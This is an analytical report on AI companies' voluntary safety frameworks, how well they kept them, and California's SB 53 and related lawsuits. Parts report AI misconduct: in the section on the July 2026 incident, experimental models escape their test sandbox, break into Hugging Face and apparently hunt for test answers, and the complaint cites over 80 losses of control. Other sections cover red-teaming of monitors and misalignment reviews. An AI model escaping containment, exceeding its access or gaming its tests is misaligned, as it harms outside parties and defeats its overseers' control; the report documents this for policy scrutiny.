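These figures do not mean the companies broke 47 percent of their promises, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed work and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have a good reason to keep its methods for catching spies secret. Some zeros also went to companies with little to protect, since several signatories mostly do not develop their own models.

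The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which was not among the 16, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. It did not publish the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek would have earned no credit for these undisclosed tests under Wang and colleagues' scoring method.

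The method could also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that described careless tests well could score as highly as one that tested carefully. The researchers could not tell whether a company had started a practice because of the commitments or would have followed it anyway. To address some of these problems, they suggested that signatories of any future commitments publish a report within six months on what they had done about each one.

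### Scoring the safety frameworks

A promise can also be easy to keep because it requires little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

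The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. But a company that adopted the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices would score 75 percent against a median of 20 percent.

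Several of the weaknesses make the frameworks hard to enforce:

- Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.
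- Companies often promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed a commitment because it learned something or because it is backing away from what it promised.

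A score of 18 percent does not measure how many promises a company kept, because the study covers policies rather than conduct. A developer might test very carefully despite having a thin framework, or ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria also follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, so companies with a different approach to risk could dispute the criteria. The quotations about who decides and what triggers a pause are stronger evidence than the scores, because readers can check them against the frameworks.

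### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is the easiest to judge, since anyone can see whether a framework exists. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 had failed to publish one. Three of the eight were Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 companies had published frameworks.

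Those 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. xAI published a draft in February 2025, which arguably met the Seoul deadline. It promised a finished version within three months but took six.

The record supports Anthropic's 2024 argument that a law was needed for companies that did less. It is weaker evidence that the largest American developers needed one, since all of them produced a framework. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and described this as an expansion of the industry's commitments. But the Seoul promise requires companies to follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

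### Late reports and an early release

The White House signatories promised a public report on each significant new model, including the results of safety tests. Developers usually call these reports system cards or model cards. In 2025 several appeared after the product or never appeared:

- OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, to paying users on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February.
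- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card.
- xAI, which had signed only the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August.

OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments gives this explanation some support, because it covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted by Wang and colleagues. But the company decides whether a model fits that description, so it can narrow the commitment without changing its wording.

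Google said that its March release was experimental and that fuller documentation would follow. This reason is weaker, because Google had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and the public was already using it. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but they could not impose a penalty.

Google said that it had tested the model before release, and a late report does not prove that a company skipped its tests. But an outsider cannot tell from a late report whether the tests were finished before release, and the report comes too late for anyone who wanted to read it before using the model.

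Companies have sometimes reported their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and that the model might have performed slightly better in some tests with better techniques. The delay was trivial, but outsiders could tell it was a breach only because the policy set a precise interval and the company chose to disclose that it had missed it.

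A company that intends to keep a commitment can also fail to do so without noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the gap to a retroactive, less favorable rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

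The most serious allegation of an early release comes from the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, in which Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-4 was "deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety ...". The deployment was a 2022 test in Bing, the search engine of OpenAI's partner Microsoft. Microsoft at first told the New York Times that the test had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that a small test had included an early version of the model and that the two companies' joint safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

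An OpenAI model reached users in a test before a required safety review, and the public learned of it from a former employee more than a year later. Because Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI's share of the blame is unclear. The test broke an internal rule rather than a public promise, since it happened before the White House commitments and before OpenAI had a public framework.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of claiming "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach. Wang and colleagues found less public evidence on security than on any other area, so outsiders can do little to test such claims until something goes wrong.

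### Promises that depend on rivals

In revising their voluntary commitments in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated their rivals' conduct as a reason to do less than they had promised.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would handle persuasion through its product rules instead. It also added the clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a rival releases a system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI promised to use the clause only after confirming that the risks had actually changed and judging that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger, but it would make both judgments itself.

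Google DeepMind had added a broader condition two months earlier. In its revised framework, the company described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers had comparable protection.

Anthropic's policy changed in stages. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. The October 2024 version extended this exception to cases where any other developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, if that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions for this reason, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government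 to regulate. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to keep out. About a week later, it applied that level to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, where one company's pause achieves little if the others continue. They quote the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually with no fixed limit to stop it.

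Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, listed this change among criticisms of Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on how it used models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that both steps were necessary for flexibility. He pointed to costly safety measures the company had taken over the same period, such as strict filters against biological misuse and the delayed release of the Mythos model.

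The companies' reasoning has some force, but it does not justify lowering every safeguard. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on a second model will prevent little. But a model that escapes its developer's control, or that a hostile state steals, creates a new danger however careless the other developers are.

When developers' promises depend on what competitors do, one developer's weaker safeguards can also allow another to weaken its own. Suppose developers A and B both have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. If A has promised only to stay more protective than the newcomer, it may drop to 4. B, whose promise depends on what others adopt, can then cite two weaker competitors and drop as well. The public loses about half of its protection, though neither company has broken its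 promise. Stelling and colleagues warned of this collective weakening after finding that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors.

Some revisions strengthened companies' commitments. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. These companies had told both critics and supporters of SB 1047 that they tested for such risks, and in these cases the tests affected what they released.

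Anthropic has also begun to document changes to its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes made since February, including those to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such a list lets critics dispute each change but gives them no power to prevent it.

So far, the leading developers have been more willing to keep promises that required extra safeguards than promises that could have required them to pause. Extra safeguards cost money and annoy some users, but a pause could make a company fall behind its competitors.

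### Outside checks in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through the same kind of access that customers have. They could learn what a model could do, but not whether the developer's staff followed the company's safety policy. Evaluators then began to work inside the companies.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor AI agents doing internal work. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer and report that it found several previously unknown weaknesses. Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk of losing control of AI agents inside the companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security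 incident involving its models. They could not question the main model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, and has repeatedly accepted their conclusions while criticizing the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate to establish this, and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

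In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section they reviewed argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

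The October review was limited. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to censor or block their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Letting a critical review appear when it could have been blocked is some evidence of good faith. But readers can't know about the reviews a company blocks, so they should be careful about drawing conclusions from the ones that appear.

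Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given up the power to block the six evaluators from publishing their findings. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman has also committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the approach.

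The first reports under the closer access came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR found it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed matters when promised safeguards depend on it, because the company can say in good faith that its duty has not yet begun.

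METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to describe which important evidence was missing, but readers could not judge that evidence for themselves.

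Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems before the outsiders begin work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting records to share with METR in August, the company found transcripts that its own search for security incidents had missed. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident.

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent on these terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them. It also helped Anthropic develop the first version of the policy whose results it now reviews. These ties are a reason for caution, but METR's published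 criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic tells it.

Funding is a further difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end their visits because it dislikes their findings.

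## What happened when the practices became law

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 has no general standard of care, no compulsory audit and no new claim for damages. Companies' responses to SB 53 therefore test the objections they made in 2024, because a company that had objected only to the omitted provisions should have accepted the new law.

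### How SB 53 works

The legislature accepted the first step of the "we already do this" argument, that the leading companies publish safety frameworks. Its findings, which open the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), credit the major developers with voluntarily making these frameworks an industry best practice. But lawmakers also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They made no finding about whether the leading companies follow their frameworks.

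The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group is covered. Each large developer must:

- Write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to address ten subjects, including the developer's risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the dangers of using its models inside the company.
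- Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
- Send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
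- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- Give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against them.

The developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. It could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them, much as the Seoul commitments had allowed.

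A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, even if nobody is harmed. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company subject to all the duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Like a first fine under SB 1047, that might not be enough to make a company finish its tests while a rival went ahead. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

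A company may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised to have outside biologists review any sign of increased risk could delete the promise on Wednesday, release the model on Friday and explain the change three weeks later. It would still have to publish a report on release day describing the steps it had taken under its framework, so attentive readers might notice the missing review. The law does not define a good justification, so critics and journalists must judge the company's reasons.

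### What California left out

The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a "kill switch" and third-party audits among the proposals that did not become law.

| Subject | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework |
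| Damages | The state could sue for them | No provision |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Full shutdown | The developer had to be able to do it | No requirement |
| Yearly signed statement | Yes | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raised the risk of a critical harm | Usually within 15 days, mostly for events that have already hurt someone |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation |
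| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | None |

SB 53 resembles the first two parts of the "deterrence model" that Anthropic proposed in July 2024 but omits the third, shared liability for a poor plan. Existing tort law still applies, so a victim's lawyer can cite a company's published framework in court.

### Which objections survived

Once liability was gone, opponents changed their emphasis. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they now complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private talks with Wiener's office. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors.

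That was a little unfair, since the industry's letters had raised the cost and patchwork objections in 2024. The trade associations also split over SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed it "unless amended". In 2024 the California Chamber had told Newsom that no amendment could save SB 1047. Its softer position on SB 53 suggests that the content of the earlier bill had mattered to it. To protect trade secrets, the final law lets companies black out sensitive passages if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

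Anthropic's endorsement is the best evidence that its earlier objections were sincere. It had asked for a law based on self-written plans and supported one when it came. It even accepted fines for violations that had harmed no one. Such fines had been a common complaint about the July 2024 text of SB 1047, although the maximum was now a tenth of what that text would have allowed for a $100 million model. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the law, because it already published a framework and the legislature had not taken up its offer to share liability.

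OpenAI did not endorse the bill before it passed. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed an alternative to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Under this proposal, which OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* explains, California would treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed the European Union's code of practice.

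The letter is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 objection to state regulation. Accepting the European code would have spared companies some duplicate work and would still have left them under binding rules. The federal half of the request is harder to defend. Safety agreements with the federal center are voluntary, so California would have accepted a promise in place of a legal duty. The legislature granted a small part of the request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, but only if they are at least substantially equivalent.

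Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had joined OpenAI in warning that state legislation of any kind would be a burden. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz, which had complained in 2024 about what SB 1047 would do to startups, still worried about them, although the new law's revenue threshold exempted them from the main duties. It now argued that California had set a precedent that could lead to 50 different state regimes.

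### New York, Illinois and Europe

The feared patchwork of state laws has so far consisted largely of variations on California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely. Illinois followed with SB 315. The EU published its final code of practice in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way.

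| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Outside evaluation | The developer explains how it uses it | The developer explains how it uses it | Generally required, with exceptions |

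The European code is the strictest of the three, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Google accepted duties in Europe that went beyond California's, which is consistent with an objection specifically to regulation by US states. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the AI Act, so its objections were not only about which government was regulating.

OpenAI also changed its position on whether states should regulate frontier models. It backed the laws in New York and Illinois, both of which have stronger requirements than SB 53 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

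### The first alleged violations

The watchdog complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of the duty to follow a published framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year.

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company committed to assessing each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards for these models listed a risk tier in any category.

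OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. This is a reasonable defense for the categories the two documents share. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI did assess that risk under the newer framework, the law required it to include a summary of the results with each release. If it did not assess the risk, it seems to have broken its own rule.

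OpenAI's possible fine is small, at most $3 million if each release counted as one violation. But the accusation shows how a legal duty can make a vague dispute more exact. Critics could compare a specific promise with a public document, and OpenAI had to argue about what the promise meant.

The two frameworks give mixed evidence for the prediction that companies would promise less once a promise could be used against them. Critics consider Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy, but OpenAI's is broader than its main policy in at least one respect, since it includes loss of control.

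### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office states that OpenAI claims it learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for answers to their test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

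OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, but SB 53 had not required it to. State officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, noted. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
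- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

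Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, but models can escape through a weakness in their test environment without deceiving anyone. The duty to publish a report with each new model did not apply either, because OpenAI had not released the models.

The law does apply to some of what happens inside a company. OpenAI's framework has to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that they evade oversight, and OpenAI has to follow the framework. But the state would first have to show which commitment in the framework OpenAI had broken.

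SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident better. Its duties began before training, and its reporting rule covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. An incident could be reportable even if nobody was injured, but it had to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A model's unprompted attack on an outside company is good evidence of such an increase. Wiener responded to the gap by saying that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. He has a strong case on reporting, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. An auditor might have found the weak test environment or might have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did.

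### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major developer to request changes to the law. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

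This definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but not agents attacking only OpenAI's own systems, which the state says also happened. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for compulsory disclosure of such attacks, 18 days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. Calvin welcomed the specific request, but said the approach sounded like "normal federalism" and found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". The company did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it.

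A cynical reading is that OpenAI gained good publicity while giving up little. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and it did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. Any new duty would also have applied to its rivals. The request still undercuts OpenAI's main argument of 2024. The company had told Wiener that the federal government should handle these risks, and it was now asking a state to regulate models before release, a stage at which even SB 53 did little.

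OpenAI also backed bills that had a real chance of becoming law. Nair reported for Forkast that on 9 September OpenAI endorsed four bills awaiting Newsom's decision, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not objected to audits in its 2024 letter, so supporting them did not reverse its position.

### The state goes to court

California's response to the incident relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

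Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

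The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are smaller, though, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million fine that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation.

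In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops Musk's AI models. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

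Both suits support Wiener's 2024 statement that developers already faced considerable legal exposure without SB 1047. They also give some support to the companies' fear that candor about risk would be used against them. It is not yet known whether the claims in either suit will succeed.

### Federal law and preemption

Companies that opposed state laws in 2024 said they wanted federal ones. Since then, the debate in Washington has mostly been about whether to stop states from regulating, with less progress on what would replace their laws.

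In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. Bonta's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the attempt, and Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force, but a federal law could preempt it.

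Congress still seemed unable to agree on rules as of 8 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom had anticipated this in his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which stressed the value of state policies "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". California itself used preemption to avoid a patchwork of local rules. SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

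The companies' positions on preemption are better evidence of their motives than their 2024 letters. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. This would have removed binding state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones, which is hard to reconcile with objecting only to who regulates. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium, and Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

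By August 2026 OpenAI was asking for something closer to what it had said it wanted in 2024. Lehane called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and hoped for one in early 2027. Altman asked for federal regulation again in September. Brundage pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's new position may well be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the company wanted in 2024 because it came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company.

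### Who checks the companies

SB 53 requires developers to disclose more to the public, but the state has few ways to verify what they disclose. The law does not require anyone outside the company to examine a developer's tests, and the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives are written by the developer. Its special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the gravest risks, although California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations.

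According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and SB 53 probably did not require the company to report them. The state learned the full number only by investigating after a widely publicized attack. Even then, Bonta alleges, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported his accusation that the company had obstructed the inquiry. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

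The law's defenders answer that it was meant as a beginning. The fullest version of this defense is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers that the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. In the writers' view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose evidence that later laws can use. The report's title comes from an approach that Newsom's expert group outlined before the bill passed, in which companies design their own practices and the government verifies their claims. Since working on the report, two of its writers have joined interested parties, one Anthropic and the other the state office that receives incident reports.

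The writers' defense is persuasive about the content of safety plans but weaker on verification, because the state can check whether a company ran the tests it promised before anyone agrees on which tests are best. They largely accept this. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

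In September 2026, California adopted what Newsom's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two new laws set up a system for certifying auditors but do not yet subject any model to an audit, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The state has until January 2029 to get its registry of auditors fully working.

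AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December, would go much further. It would station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026) and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, chaired the committee that made audits compulsory in SB 1047 in June 2024. In *RTFB* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place", and endorsed the bill on the expectation that lawmakers would fix its technical problems.

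Lawmakers introduced stricter bills the same day. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would limit the computing power that companies can devote to AI research and could cap how fast their models improve. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. No company already limits itself in these ways, so supporters cannot defend either bill by saying it writes existing practice into law.

Supporters of AB 1 can use the "we already do this" argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The bill would make that voluntary practice mandatory. It may also make auditors hard to find again. California laws usually take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so if AB 1 passes in 2027, developers could need auditors a year before the state's registry has to be ready.
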